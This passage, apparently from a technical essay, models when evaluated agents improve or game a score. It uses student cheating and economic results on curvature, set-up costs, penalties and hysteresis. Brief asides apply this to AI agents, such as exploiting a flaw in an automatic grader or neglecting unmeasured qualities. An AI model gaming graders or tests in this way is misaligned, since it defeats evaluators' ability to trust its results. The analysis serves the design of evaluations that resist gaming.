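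That some rule will work at every budget doesn't mean that the same rule will. Suppose the cheating rates are 3 again and the test score is linear, but the homework score is a square root. With s units of studying, u of cheating on the test and v of copying homework,

F_T = 2s + 3u and F_W = √(2s + 3v).

Suppose the teacher sets the grade at F_T + 4·F_W. For a student who has only studied, one more unit of effort adds 2 + 4/√(2B) to the grade if spent studying, 3 if spent cheating on the test, and 6/√(2B) if spent copying homework. Studying adds at least as much as copying homework when B is at least 0.5, and at least as much as cheating on the test when B is at most 8. The student therefore copies homework when B is below 0.5 and cheats on the test when B is above 8.

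| Budget B | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Share of effort spent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 8 | 72 | 0 | 90% |

A student with very little time copies homework, because the first few homework points are easy to get and count for a lot. A student with more time gains more by studying, because it also helps on the test. After 8 units of studying, the homework score rises so slowly that studying mainly raises the test score. Cheating on the test raises that score faster, so every unit beyond 8 goes into cheating.

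Ability is neutral in this example and the student can move effort freely, yet the share of effort spent cheating rises gradually toward 100%. This is because the amount the student can still gain from the homework score changes with B. An evaluator who saw higher-ability students cheating more might wrongly conclude that ability makes cheating relatively easier, when the problem is an outdated rule.

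The teacher can fix the rule by raising the homework weight from 4 to 8, so that students with budgets from 2 to 32 only study. To make the rule work for every budget, the teacher can instead square the homework score before adding it to the test score. This removes the square root, so a unit of studying always adds 4 to the grade and a unit of cheating adds 3. The same approach works whenever students differ only in B and studying has a κ of 1. The evaluator undoes the leveling off in each feature and then applies a linear rule, which requires knowing how each feature levels off.

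#### Students with different strengths

One rule may not work for everyone if students differ in their relative rates. Alon and colleagues give an example with two types of student. For the first type, studying adds 4 to the test score and r to the homework score, while cheating adds 9 to the homework score. For the second type, the two scores are swapped. A teacher with only one type in the class could get them to study by ignoring the score they can fake. With both types in the class, the outcome depends on r:

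- If r is 6, equal weights work, since studying adds 10 to the total and cheating adds 9.
- If r is 4, no linear rule works. The first type studies only if the test has at least 1.25 times the weight of the homework, and the second type needs the reverse. But a grade equal to the lower of the two scores works for both, because cheating raises only one score.
- If r is 1, no monotone rule works.

The last case fails because each type can beat the other's honest results by cheating part of the time. A student of the first type who only studies gets 4 on the test and 1 on the homework. By spending half the time cheating, that student gets 2 and 5, which beats the 1 and 4 that the second type gets by studying. The teacher must therefore give a higher grade for 4 and 1 than for 1 and 4 to keep the first type honest, but must do the opposite to keep the second type honest.

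Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that linear rules are enough applies to one agent, or to a group with identical rates. In a mixed group, gaming can become unavoidable for some agents even though κ is 1 for each of them. If ability changes what people are good at as well as how much they can do, a class with a wide range of ability is harder to grade than any one of its students would be alone.

### How repeated tests break up the switch

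Another advantage of studying over cheating is that knowledge lasts. In *Stateful Strategic Regression*, Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) extend Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom to several rounds of tests and homework. In their example, a unit of studying adds 1 to each score, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to only one of them. A student can match a unit of studying with 2/3 of a unit of cheating, split evenly between the two scores, so no monotone rule can induce studying in a single round. But knowledge from one round also counts in all later rounds, and Harris and colleagues show that with three or more rounds, a teacher can induce studying by weighting the test and homework equally.

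Suppose there are three rounds. A unit of studying in the first round adds 1 to the grade in every round, or 3 in total. A unit of studying in the second round adds 2 in total, and one in the third adds 1. A unit of cheating adds 1.5 in total, whichever round it is done in. The student therefore studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the last.

The student still either only studies or only cheats within each round, but over a whole course the single large switch becomes a series of smaller ones. In a course of ten rounds with the same weights, a student with a cheating rate of 3 cheats only in the last round. At a rate of 5 the student cheats in the last two, and at 11 in the last five. The student cheats from the beginning only if the rate is above 20. If ability raises the cheating rate relative to the studying rate, cheating spreads backward from the end of the course, one round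 at a time.

Harris and colleagues prove that, as long as cheating leaves no lasting benefit and studying leaves some, a long enough course can always induce studying at the start. This result depends on their assumption that whatever students retain after a round never fades. If skill fades between tests, as in Huang and colleagues' model, the value of studying has a limit. With the figures used earlier for that model (80% of skill kept and a β of 0.9), a unit of studying is worth at most 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …, or about 3.6. With the weights above, a cheating rate higher than about 7.1 would beat that in a course of any length. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, gaming takes so little effort that the evaluator's best design gives agents no incentive to improve.

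## Rising marginal costs: the gradual mix

A student who wants ten more points by cheating starts with the easiest ones, such as the answers visible on a neighbor's paper. Further points take more planning and carry more risk. Points from studying can also get harder to gain if the student starts with whatever is quickest to learn. If doing more of one activity mainly makes further gains from that activity harder, the student can save effort by doing some of each, and the sharp switch becomes a gradual mix.

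Some forms of punishment can also make the marginal cost of copying rise. Suppose the chance that a teacher notices copying is proportional to g, the number of copied answers. If the punishment is the same however much the student copied, the expected punishment is proportional to g, and every copied answer adds the same amount. If the teacher instead takes off marks for each copied answer, the expected punishment is proportional to g², and each answer adds more than the one before.

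### How curvature sets the sharpness

Let improvement cost p·x^k/k and gaming cost q·g^k/k, with k above 1. Dividing by k simplifies the marginal costs to p·x^(k−1) for improvement and q·g^(k−1) for gaming. The exponent k is the *curvature* of the costs. When k is 2, the marginal cost at ten points is ten times the marginal cost at one point. When k is 1.1, it is only 26% higher, so the costs are almost linear.

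The student mixes the two activities so that their marginal costs are equal, p·x^(k−1) = q·g^(k−1). Rearranging gives

g/x = (p/q)^(1/(k−1)).

In the running example, p is 1/a and q is 4/a², so p/q is a/4. With k = 2, the ratio of gaming to improvement is also a/4, so the gaming share is a/(a + 4). With k = 1.1, the ratio is (a/4)^10.

| Ability | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1.5 | k = 1.1 | Linear costs (k = 1) |
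|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 41% | 33% | 20% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3.2 | 47% | 44% | 39% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 5 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 16 | 67% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | 100% |

With k = 2, the gaming share rises gradually through the crossing point, where ability is 4 and the share is 50%. It rises by 17 percentage points between abilities of 2 and 4, by another 17 between 4 and 8, and by 13 between 8 and 16. A teacher who plotted these shares without knowing the costs would have no reason to pick out 4.

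As k approaches 1, the exponent 1/(k−1) grows without limit. Raising a/4 to a very high power gives almost zero if a is below 4 and a very large number if a is above 4, so the sharp switch is the limiting case of the gradual mix. For any k above 1, the share changes continuously with a, but a teacher who has only seen students with abilities of 2 and 8 could not tell k = 1.1 from a sharp switch.

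The bias of ability matters as much as the curvature. With the power-law costs from earlier, p/q equals (a/a*)^(n−m), so

g/x = (a/a*)^((n−m)/(k−1)).

For the gaming share to rise from 10% to 90%, g/x has to rise from 1/9 to 9, so ability has to multiply by 81^((k−1)/(n−m)). In the running example, where n − m is 1, this is an 81-fold rise if k is 2, a ninefold rise if k is 1.5 and a 55% rise if k is 1.1. But if n − m were 0.1, it would take an 81-fold rise even with k = 1.1. A slow drift toward gaming could therefore come from strongly rising marginal costs or from a weak bias toward gaming, and data on gaming shares alone aren't enough to tell which. If ability favors neither gaming nor real improvement, the gaming share doesn't change with ability, whatever the value of k.

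Curvature also determines how much the student saves by mixing. At an ability of 4, earning half the points each way costs 50% less than using one method if k is 2, but only 7% less if k is 1.1. When mixing saves so little, a small difference between the methods changes the mix more. The student in the last section dislikes cheating and counts each cheated point as 10% more costly than it is. At an ability of 4, this lowers the gaming share from 50% to 48% if k is 2, and to 28% if k is 1.1. With linear costs, the student doesn't cheat at all. A small penalty or a mild appeal to honesty should therefore work best when costs are close to linear and the student's ability is near the crossing.

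### When the reward changes the mix

As long as both costs have the same exponent, the reward affects how many points the student earns and how much the student learns, but not the gaming share. With k = 2 and a pass mark of 10 points, students of ability 1, 4 and 16 earn 8, 5 and 2 points by studying and the rest by cheating, so the abler students learn less for the test. If the reward is open-ended and is 1 for every point, they earn 1, 4 and 16 points by studying and 0.25, 4 and 64 by cheating. The gaming shares are 20%, 50% and 80% in both cases, but the abler students learn more under the open-ended reward, so a rising gaming share doesn't by itself show that real quality is falling.

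If the exponents differ, whether the gaming share rises or falls with ability can depend on the reward. Suppose studying has an exponent of 1.5, and cheating has an exponent of 3 because opportunities to cheat run out quickly. The coefficients p and q are the same as before, so ability is still biased toward gaming.

| Ability | Gaming share with a pass mark of 10 | Gaming share with an open-ended reward of 1 per point |
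|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 4 | 17% | 11% |
| 16 | 32% | 3% |

When a pass mark fixes the total, a student for whom cheating has become relatively easier replaces some studying with cheating. With an open-ended reward, abler students want many more points, and most of the extra points come from studying because the effort needed for each additional point from cheating rises so steeply. As ability a rises from 1 to 16, the points from studying grow as a², from 1 to 256, while those from cheating grow only as a/2, from 0.5 to 8.

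Students can mix studying and cheating even when only one marginal cost rises. In the earlier example, they mixed when every point gained by studying cost 10 and only the marginal cost of cheating rose. The sharp switch requires both costs to be linear, or nearly so, over the range of points the student wants.

### Steering a student who mixes

Rising marginal costs also change what an evaluator can achieve by adjusting the scoring rule. Efthymiou and colleagues, whose patient with a heart-risk score appeared in the last section, prove a version of the curvature formula for any number of features. Let v be the amount by which a unit of effort on a feature improves the score, counting knock-on effects on other features, and let c be the feature's cost coefficient. The agent's effort on each feature is then proportional to

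(v/c)^(1/(k−1)).

Where every unit of effort adds one point, this is the formula above. (Their cost function also takes the k-th root of the total, which doesn't change which way of passing costs least.)

Suppose a unit of effort on diet improves the patient's score by 1.2, a unit of effort on medication improves it by 1, and both have a cost coefficient of 1. With linear costs, the patient only changes diet, but with k = 2, medication still gets 45% of the effort. Now suppose the doctor misjudges the weights, and a unit of effort on diet adds only 0.9. The patient switches entirely to medication with linear costs, while with k = 2, medication's share rises only to 53%. Rising marginal costs prevent the doctor from eliminating the less desirable effort, but they also make mistakes in the rule less damaging.

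Efthymiou and colleagues measure success by β, the size of the desirable effort divided by the size of all effort, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. With linear costs, the evaluator achieves the maximum β of 1 as soon as some desirable feature gives more score per unit of cost than every undesirable one. With k = 2 and equal cost coefficients, achieving a given β requires the combined contribution of the desirable features to be at least β/√(1−β²) times that of the undesirable ones. This ratio is about 2 for a β of 0.9 and 7 for a β of 0.99, and no finite ratio achieves a β of 1.

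A good rule is also harder to find when there are several desirable features, because the average of two good rules can be a bad one. Say k is 1.5, so that effort is proportional to the square of v/c, and all cost coefficients are 1. One rule gives diet a contribution of 1 and medication 0.9, and another gives exercise 1 and medication 0.9. Under either rule, 55% of the effort is desirable. Under their average, diet and exercise contribute 0.5 each and medication 0.9, and the desirable share drops to 38%. Efthymiou and colleagues prove that if there is only one desirable feature and k is between 1 and 3, averaging two good rules always gives another good one.

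They also study agents who are unsure how much each feature counts. When k is 2 and the uncertainties about different features are independent, the agent puts more effort into features with a higher expected contribution and less into those it is less sure about. A teacher who is vague about how much an easily faked assignment will count therefore discourages faking it. Being vague about the part that requires real learning has the opposite effect.

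### When studying and cheating affect each other's costs

The formulas so far assume that cheating leaves the cost of studying unchanged. The last section made the opposite assumption, that an hour of either activity makes the next hour of both equally tiring. A single extra term covers the cases in between. Let the total cost be

p·x²/2 + q·g²/2 + h·x·g, where h = ρ·√(pq).

The number ρ (rho) measures how doing more of one activity changes the marginal cost of the other. If ρ is positive, that cost rises, and economists call the activities *substitutes*. If ρ is negative, it falls, and the activities are *complements*. If ρ is zero, this is the earlier model with k = 2.

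The marginal cost of improvement is now p·x + h·g and that of gaming is q·g + h·x. Setting them equal gives

g/x = (p − h)/(q − h),

provided that both differences are positive. To see what happens otherwise, take a student who earns all S points by studying. The last of those points has a marginal cost of p·S, and a first point of cheating would cost h·S, so cheating begins only when p is larger than h. In the same way, the student stops studying altogether once q is smaller than h. In terms of ρ, the student mixes only while p/q is between ρ² and 1/ρ². In the running example, that means an ability between 4ρ² and 4/ρ².

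| Ability | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 33% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 54% | 56% | 61% | 77% |
| 8 | 61% | 67% | 82% | 100% |
| 16 | 71% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

With ρ = 0.8, the student only studies below an ability of 2.56, mixes studying and cheating between 2.56 and 6.25, and only cheats above 6.25. The gaming share still rises continuously from zero, but the whole change happens within a 2.4-fold range of ability. With ρ = 0.95, the range is 3.61 to 4.43. At ρ = 1, it shrinks to the single point 4, because the cost becomes (√p·x + √q·g)²/2, which depends only on one weighted total of x and g. The activities are then perfect substitutes, and the sharp switch returns.

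If ρ is above 1, combining the activities adds a cost beyond that of the total effort, so the student uses only one method at any given ability and switches abruptly at an ability of 4. For example, a half-copied essay could be easier to detect than a fully copied one because its writing style changes.

When the two activities are complements, ρ is negative and so is h. This means p − h and q − h are always positive, so the student does both activities at every ability. The share also responds less to ability. As ability rises from 1 to 16, the share rises from 29% to 71% when ρ is −0.5, compared with 20% to 80% when there is no interaction.

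#### What makes the activities compete or help each other

Two activities compete when they draw on something the agent can't easily get more of. A student with one evening left before a test can spend it learning the material or preparing a crib sheet. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of factory workers who earn a fixed amount per item. The workers may make more items of lower quality if quality is hard to measure, or neglect the machines if someone does monitor quality. For an AI agent, the shared resource is computation, which is the budget in Wang and Huang's model.

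Some gaming hardly competes with improvement for time or effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving geography students answers to questions on the statewide tests, to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Handing over answers takes minutes and leaves plenty of time for teaching, so ρ is close to zero. It can still reduce teaching, because a teacher gains less from teaching students who already have the answers. But that effect comes from the reward and would occur even if ρ were exactly zero.

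One activity helps the other when the same work is useful for both. A programmer who reads a failing test closely to fix the code also learns what the test checks, which makes it easier to write code that passes without working. Gaming can also help real improvement, as when a student memorizes old exam papers and learns some of the subject. The heart patient's diet is a related case, since one effort improves two features. Similarly, Wang and Huang point out that an AI agent's reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They conclude that effort on measured qualities may also improve unmeasured ones, which reduces the distortion in their model but doesn't remove it.

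Ability lowers the costs of both studying and cheating before the student has done any of either, so it shows up in p and q. A negative ρ means that studying for this particular test lowers the cost of cheating on it. The difference matters if a teacher wants to know whether assigning more reading will make cheating easier.

#### Why the sign matters to an evaluator

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general model allows for any interaction between activities. A worker chooses efforts t1, t2 and so on at a cost of C(t1, t2, …) and receives α_i for each unit of activity i. If the worker does some of every activity, then

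α_i = C_i for every i,

where C_i is the marginal cost of activity i. An evaluator who sees only the score pays the same for improvement and gaming, so the condition reduces to equal marginal costs.

How the marginal cost of one activity changes with the amount of the other is the *cross-partial* C12, which is the h of the interaction model. For two activities, differentiating the conditions shows that a small rise in the reward for activity 1 changes activity 2 by

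−C12/(C11·C22 − C12²)

per unit of reward. C11 and C22 describe how quickly each activity's own marginal cost rises, and the denominator is positive for the cost functions considered here, as long as ρ is between −1 and 1. If C12 is positive, rewarding one activity reduces the other. If it is negative, rewarding one increases both.

The same holds in reverse for penalties. Suppose a student of ability 4 earns 1 for every point, and the teacher introduces spot checks that take away an average of 0.1 per cheated point.

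| Interaction | Points studied / cheated without checks | Points studied / cheated with checks |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.8 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 3.1 / 1.1 |
| ρ = 0 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3.6 |
| ρ = −0.5 | 8 / 8 | 7.7 / 7.5 |

When cheating and studying compete strongly, a 10% penalty halves the cheating and raises the studying by 40%. When they help each other, the penalty barely reduces the cheating and slightly reduces the studying. Competition makes a student's behavior more sensitive to ability, but also easier for the teacher to change.

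Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same cross-partial to ask how strongly a school should reward teachers for test scores in basic skills when it can't measure higher-order thinking. In their formula, the best reward is

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)),

where B1 and B2 are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, r is the teacher's aversion to risk and σ² is the amount of noise in the test. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1. With B1, B2 and C22 all equal to 1, the best reward is then 0.5 if C12 is 0.5, and 1.5 if C12 is −0.5. If thinking skills are worth three times as much as basic skills and C12 is 0.5, the formula gives −0.5, meaning that the school should penalize high scores in basic skills in order to protect the teaching of thinking skills.

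These formulas apply only when the worker does some of each activity. At a corner, where the worker does none of one activity, a small change in that activity's reward may have no effect. For example, with ρ = 0.8, a student of ability 2 doesn't cheat, so making cheating slightly less attractive changes nothing.

### When the first point isn't free

In the curvature model, the marginal cost of gaming starts at zero, so even the least able student does some cheating. This result comes from the choice of formula and isn't evidence about how real students behave.

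In Wang and Huang's model, an unlimited return to the first bit of effort rules out corners. This condition, which economists call the *Inada condition*, amounts to the same assumption. With k = 2, a student of ability 1 who puts effort E into cheating gets √(E/2) points. The first 0.01 units of effort yield about 7 points per unit, and the first 0.0001 yield about 70 per unit. Since the return at zero effort is infinite, a student who puts no effort into cheating always gains by moving a little there, however good studying is.

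Wang and Huang state their main result both with and without the Inada condition. They argue that corner solutions, where an agent abandons some aspect of quality entirely, strengthen their case. The condition makes more difference to the effect of rising ability. Consider an agent in their model that gives twice as much weight to a quality the evaluator measures as to an equally important one it doesn't. If effort e produces quality √e, which satisfies the condition, the agent puts 20% of its effort into the unmeasured quality whatever its budget. If effort produces quality ln(1 + e), whose marginal return at zero effort is finite, the unmeasured quality gets nothing until the budget exceeds 1. Its share then rises to 25% at a budget of 4 and approaches a third. In this second case, a more capable agent neglects the unmeasured quality less, though it never reaches the even split the evaluator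 would want.

The example also shows that a shared budget doesn't necessarily lead to a corner, where all effort goes to one activity. With √e, the two qualities compete for every unit of effort, but the agent still works on both because the first unit of each is so productive. In the interaction model, the first point of cheating has a marginal cost of h·S for a student who has been studying, so a positive ρ produces corners again.

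A positive starting cost has the same effect without any interaction. Suppose the marginal costs in the running example are p·(10 + x) and q·(10 + g), so each doubles over the first ten points. With a pass mark of 10, cheating begins at an ability of 2, where its first point costs the same as the last point of studying (10q = 20p). Studying ends at an ability of 8.

| Pass mark | Ability at which cheating begins | Ability at which studying ends |
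|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 44 |

For a student who needs only one point, the marginal costs of gaming and real improvement barely rise, so the costs are effectively linear and the student switches almost abruptly from one to the other as ability rises. A student who needs a hundred points uses up the easy opportunities for both and mixes them over a wide range of ability. The same class could therefore switch abruptly on a short quiz and shift gradually on a long exam. In the pure curvature model, by contrast, the pass mark does not affect the gaming share.

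The evaluator's own choice can also jump when the marginal cost of effort is positive at zero effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that if the first bit of effort costs the worker C′(0) per unit, no reward below that rate has any effect. An employer who wants even a little effort must therefore pay at least C′(0) per unit, and must also compensate a risk-averse worker for noise in the measurement. That compensation is at least r·C′(0)²·σ²/2, so the employer faces a fixed cost of providing any incentive. The worker has no set-up cost and may still increase effort smoothly as ability rises.

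### Making substitutes behave like complements

An evaluator can change how the rewards for two activities combine, even when it can't easily change how tiring the activities are. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study an agent who sees two activities as substitutes and is inclined to specialize, while the employer sees them as complements and wants both. They find that the best pay scheme must make the agent see the activities as complements too, by giving large rewards only for success on several dimensions at once. Such schemes are typically *nonmonotone*, meaning that more success doesn't always bring more pay, so they fall outside the class of rules that Kleinberg and Raghavan considered.

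Suppose a worker has eight hours to divide between two tasks, and each hour adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success at one of them. If the employer pays separately for each success, the worker puts all eight hours into whichever task pays more. If the employer pays only when both tasks succeed, that plan earns nothing, while spending four hours on each task gives a 40% chance of success at each and a 16% chance of being paid. An hour on one task is now worth more when the worker has put more hours into the other, even though the hours are just as tiring as before.

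Teachers don't want a balance of studying and cheating, so they can't apply this to x and g directly. They can instead make the reward for the score also depend on a measure that only studying raises. Suppose that passing a course takes 10 points on a written test and a pass on an oral exam, which requires as much knowledge as earning 6 of those points by studying. Without the oral exam, and with k = 2, a student of ability 16 would earn 2 points by studying and 8 by cheating. With the oral exam, the student has to earn at least 6 points by studying, so the gaming share falls from 80% to 40%. A student of ability 1 would already earn 8 points by studying, so the oral exam doesn't change what that student does.

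The oral exam works because it lets the teacher observe improvement separately. If students could fake it as easily as the written test, requiring both would just mean they had to fake two tests. If the teacher sees only the sum x + g, no reward can depend on having achieved both.

Saeedi and Shourideh (2026), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, prove a similar point for rating agencies. Their agent can do productive work or "window dressing", which raises the agency's indicator without adding value, and buyers pay according to the agency's published rating. If both kinds of effort affect the indicator only through one combined index, such as the sum x + g, the agent reaches any level of the index with the lowest-cost mix of the two, and no rating can encourage one kind over the other.

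A single noisy indicator can still help distinguish productive effort from window dressing, however. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples, productive effort raises both the average result and the variability of results, while window dressing raises only the average. Very good results are then relatively stronger evidence of productive effort. If window dressing is the easier way to raise the average, the best rating system shows good results in detail but groups poor ones together. This increases the reward for productive effort, which, unlike window dressing, has a chance of producing an outstanding result.

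Rewarding only joint success can also introduce a new jump. Suppose the worker with two tasks can work up to 20 hours and earns 100 if both succeed. If the hours are split evenly, two give a 1% chance of success, eight give 16% and twenty give 100%. Because the chance grows with the square of the hours, it is best to work either all 20 hours or none. A worker for whom each hour costs slightly more than 5 does nothing, and a slightly abler one, for whom it costs less than 5, works the full 20. The abrupt switch is now between not working and working, instead of between tasks. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study a related case in which a manager oversees several projects that may be complements or substitutes, and the manager's payoff first curves upward with effort and later levels off. They find that effort can be too concentrated on some tasks, and that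 the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", or sensitive to small changes.

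## One-off costs: when gaming starts with a jump

In the curvature model with k = 2, every student cheats a little, because gaining the first point by cheating takes almost no effort. But often the first point takes the most effort. A student who wants to use a leaked answer key has to find it first, and a programmer who wants to exploit a flaw in an automatic grader has to discover it first. The search takes the same effort whether it then yields one point or fifty.

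Now add such a *set-up cost*, F, to the model with k = 2 and no interaction. A student who games at all pays

p·x²/2 + q·g²/2 + F,

while a student who only studies pays p·x²/2. The set-up cost leaves both marginal costs unchanged, so a student who has paid it mixes the two activities as before, with a gaming share of a/(a + 4) in the running example. To decide whether to pay it, the student compares the best plan that includes cheating with the best plan that doesn't, and cheats if the first is better by at least F.

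The result combines a sharp switch with a gradual mix. At some level of ability, the gaming share jumps between zero and a substantial fraction, and it changes gradually on the side where it is above zero. The share skips small values because a point or two gained by cheating is worth less than F.

### With a pass mark, the less able may be the ones who game

Take a pass mark of 10 points and a set-up cost of 8, and assume for now that passing is worth enough for everyone to try. Earning all 10 points by studying costs 50/a. The cheapest mix costs 200/(a(a + 4)) before the set-up cost, so cheating saves

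50/a − 200/(a(a + 4)) = 50/(a + 4).

This saving shrinks as ability rises and equals 8 at an ability of 2.25. Only students up to that ability cheat.

| Ability | Cost of studying only | Saving from cheating, before F | Gaming share if F = 8 | F = 32/a² | Gaming share if F = 32/a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 32 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 9.1 | 27% | 14.2 | 0% |
| 2 | 25 | 8.3 | 33% | 8 | 33% |
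| 4 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0% | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0% | 0.125 | 80% |

With a set-up cost of F = 8, the gaming share climbs to 36% as ability rises and then drops to zero, even though cheating keeps getting cheaper relative to studying. A student of ability 16 can pass honestly at a cost of 3.1, so cheating could never save enough to cover the set-up cost. The fluent French speaker in the beginners' test is in the same position. This argument required ability to be biased toward improvement when there was no set-up cost, but with one it can hold even when ability is biased toward gaming.

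Whether anyone cheats also depends on how much passing is worth. Hu and colleagues assume that candidates game only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than acceptance is worth. Here, if passing is worth less than about 22, nobody cheats, because students with ability below 2.25 don't find it worthwhile to pass either way, and those above study. A higher pass mark can increase cheating. Raising it to 20 quadruples the saving, and students up to an ability of 21 then cheat, provided they still want to pass.

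The direction changes if abler students also find the loophole more easily. Suppose the set-up cost is 32/a², which is 8 for a student of ability 2 but only 2 at an ability of 4. Cheating then starts at an *entry point* of about 1.95, where the gaming share jumps from zero to 33%, and the share rises gradually from there. Cheating stays worthwhile as ability keeps rising only if the set-up cost falls faster than the saving. If the set-up cost is 10/√a, cheating is worthwhile only between abilities of 1 and 16. The gaming share jumps from zero to 20% at an ability of 1, rises to 80%, and drops back to zero at 16.

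### With an open-ended reward, the more able game

Suppose F is still 8, but the student now earns a reward of 1 for every point instead of for reaching a pass mark. A student of ability a studies until one more point would cost 1, which yields a score of a from studying, whether or not the student also cheats. Cheating adds another a²/4 points at a cost of a²/8, for a net gain of a²/8 before the set-up cost F. This gain equals F when ability is 8. Students below this ability only study, while a student just above it earns about 8 points by studying and 16 by cheating, a gaming share of 67%.

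The same set-up cost therefore confines cheating to weak students in one case and to strong students in the other. Under a pass mark, cheating can only replace studying, so it can't be worth more than the studying it replaces, and an able student's studying costs little. Under an open-ended reward, cheating brings in extra points that are worth the same to everyone, and able students can get more of them before the cost becomes too high. For a pass mark S and a reward of w per point, the gains before F are:

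- **Pass mark:** S²p²/(2(p + q))
- **Open-ended reward:** w²/(2q)

A lower q raises both. A lower p reduces the first and has no effect on the second.

With a set-up cost, ability can change the gaming share even when it is neutral, meaning that it lowers the costs of studying and cheating in the same proportion. Suppose cheating always costs four times as much as studying, with p = 1/a and q = 4/a. Without a set-up cost, every student has a gaming share of 20%. With a set-up cost of F = 8, the share is still 20% for students with an ability of up to 1.25 under the pass mark, and for those with an ability of at least 64 under the open-ended reward. All other students only study.

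An evaluator could also notice gaming from a sudden rise in scores under the open-ended reward, but not under the pass mark. Under the open-ended reward, the score triples from 8 to 24 at the entry point, while the student learns exactly as much as before. Under the pass mark, the score is 10 on both sides of 2.25, though students just below 2.25 learn only 6.4 points' worth of material.

Many real tests combine the two forms by rewarding every point up to a maximum. If the test above has a maximum score of 30, cheating still starts at an ability of 8. Very able students can get close to full marks honestly, and for them the maximum works like a pass mark, so cheating stops at an ability of about 52. The gaming share reaches 93% by that point, then falls to zero.

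With a higher set-up cost, F, gaming starts at a higher ability and with a bigger jump. If the reward is 1 per point and there is no maximum, a student for whom cheating is only just worthwhile gains 2F points from it. When F is 0.5, cheating starts at an ability of 2 and accounts for 33% of the student's points. When F is 32, it starts at an ability of 16 and accounts for 80%. As F approaches zero, the jump disappears and the gradual mix returns.

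### Penalties as set-up costs

Suppose a school searches one student in ten during an exam, and anyone caught with notes suffers a loss of 80, however much they copied. The expected penalty is 8, so it has the same effect as F = 8 in the examples above. If the expected penalty instead grows with the square of the amount copied, it becomes part of q.

Without penalties, a student of ability 4 facing a pass mark of 10 earns 5 points honestly and 5 by cheating, which saves 6.25 compared with earning all 10 honestly. A fixed expected penalty of 5 therefore changes nothing, while one of 7 stops the cheating. A penalty that doubles q reduces the cheating from 5 points to 3.3, but no finite increase in q stops it, because the first fraction of a point gained by cheating still involves almost no effort or penalty. With a constant penalty per point, cheating falls gradually, to 3 points when the penalty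 is 1 per point and to zero when it is 2.5.

A fixed penalty therefore works well if it is large enough to stop a student from cheating at all. A student who cheats anyway has no reason to copy less, because the penalty for copying ten answers is the same as for copying one.

Abler students may be harder to catch, which lowers the expected penalty, but they may also have more to lose, such as a place at a good university, which raises it. The table shows what happens if the first effect is larger, if the two cancel out, and if the second is larger.

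| Expected penalty | Who cheats with a pass mark of 10 | Who cheats with a reward of 1 per point |
|---|---|---|
| 8/a (abler students are harder to catch) | Ability above 0.8 | Ability above 4 |
| 8 (the effects cancel out) | Ability below 2.25 | Ability above 8 |
| 8a (abler students have more to lose) | Ability below 1.2 | Ability above 64 |

With a pass mark, the trend in the penalty determines whether the weaker or the stronger students cheat. The stronger students cheat in every row when the reward is open-ended, and the trend then affects only the ability level at which cheating starts.

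One natural penalty for cheating is to cancel the student's whole score, including the points earned honestly. Abler students then have more honest points to lose, but they still start cheating once their ability is high enough, because the points gained by cheating grow with the square of ability while honest points grow only in proportion to it. With a reward of 1 per point, students start cheating at an ability of 2.25 if the chance of being caught is 20%, and at 12 if it is 50%. The penalty also makes those who cheat study less, because they may lose the points they earn by studying. At an ability of 2.25, a student who decides to cheat cuts their studying from 2.25 points to 1.8.

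### Why gaming can outlast its cause

A penalty applies on each test, but a student who has found an answer key or built a tool may be able to reuse it. If so, that first effort has already been spent and no longer affects the decision to cheat. Later tests then follow the model without a set-up cost, in which everyone cheats to some extent.

Suppose a student of ability 8 has already incurred the one-off cost F = 8 under the open-ended reward, and the teacher then halves the reward to 0.5 per point. Cheating now brings a net gain of only 2 per test. A student planning for one test would not incur a cost of 8 for that gain, but the student who has already incurred it keeps cheating, and the gaming share stays at 67%. The same can happen when ability changes. Under the pass mark, a student who bought a reusable key at ability 2 and later reaches 4 earns half the points by cheating, while a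 classmate who reached 4 without buying a key only studies. The two now have the same ability and incentives, so a student's ability is no longer enough to predict the gaming share.

Economists call this persistence *hysteresis*. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied it for a firm that can enter or leave a market while its product's price fluctuates randomly. The price at which an idle firm enters is higher than its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost. The price at which an active firm leaves is lower than its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the two prices, a firm remains active or idle, whichever it already was. Dixit found that hysteresis is significant even when the sunk costs are small.

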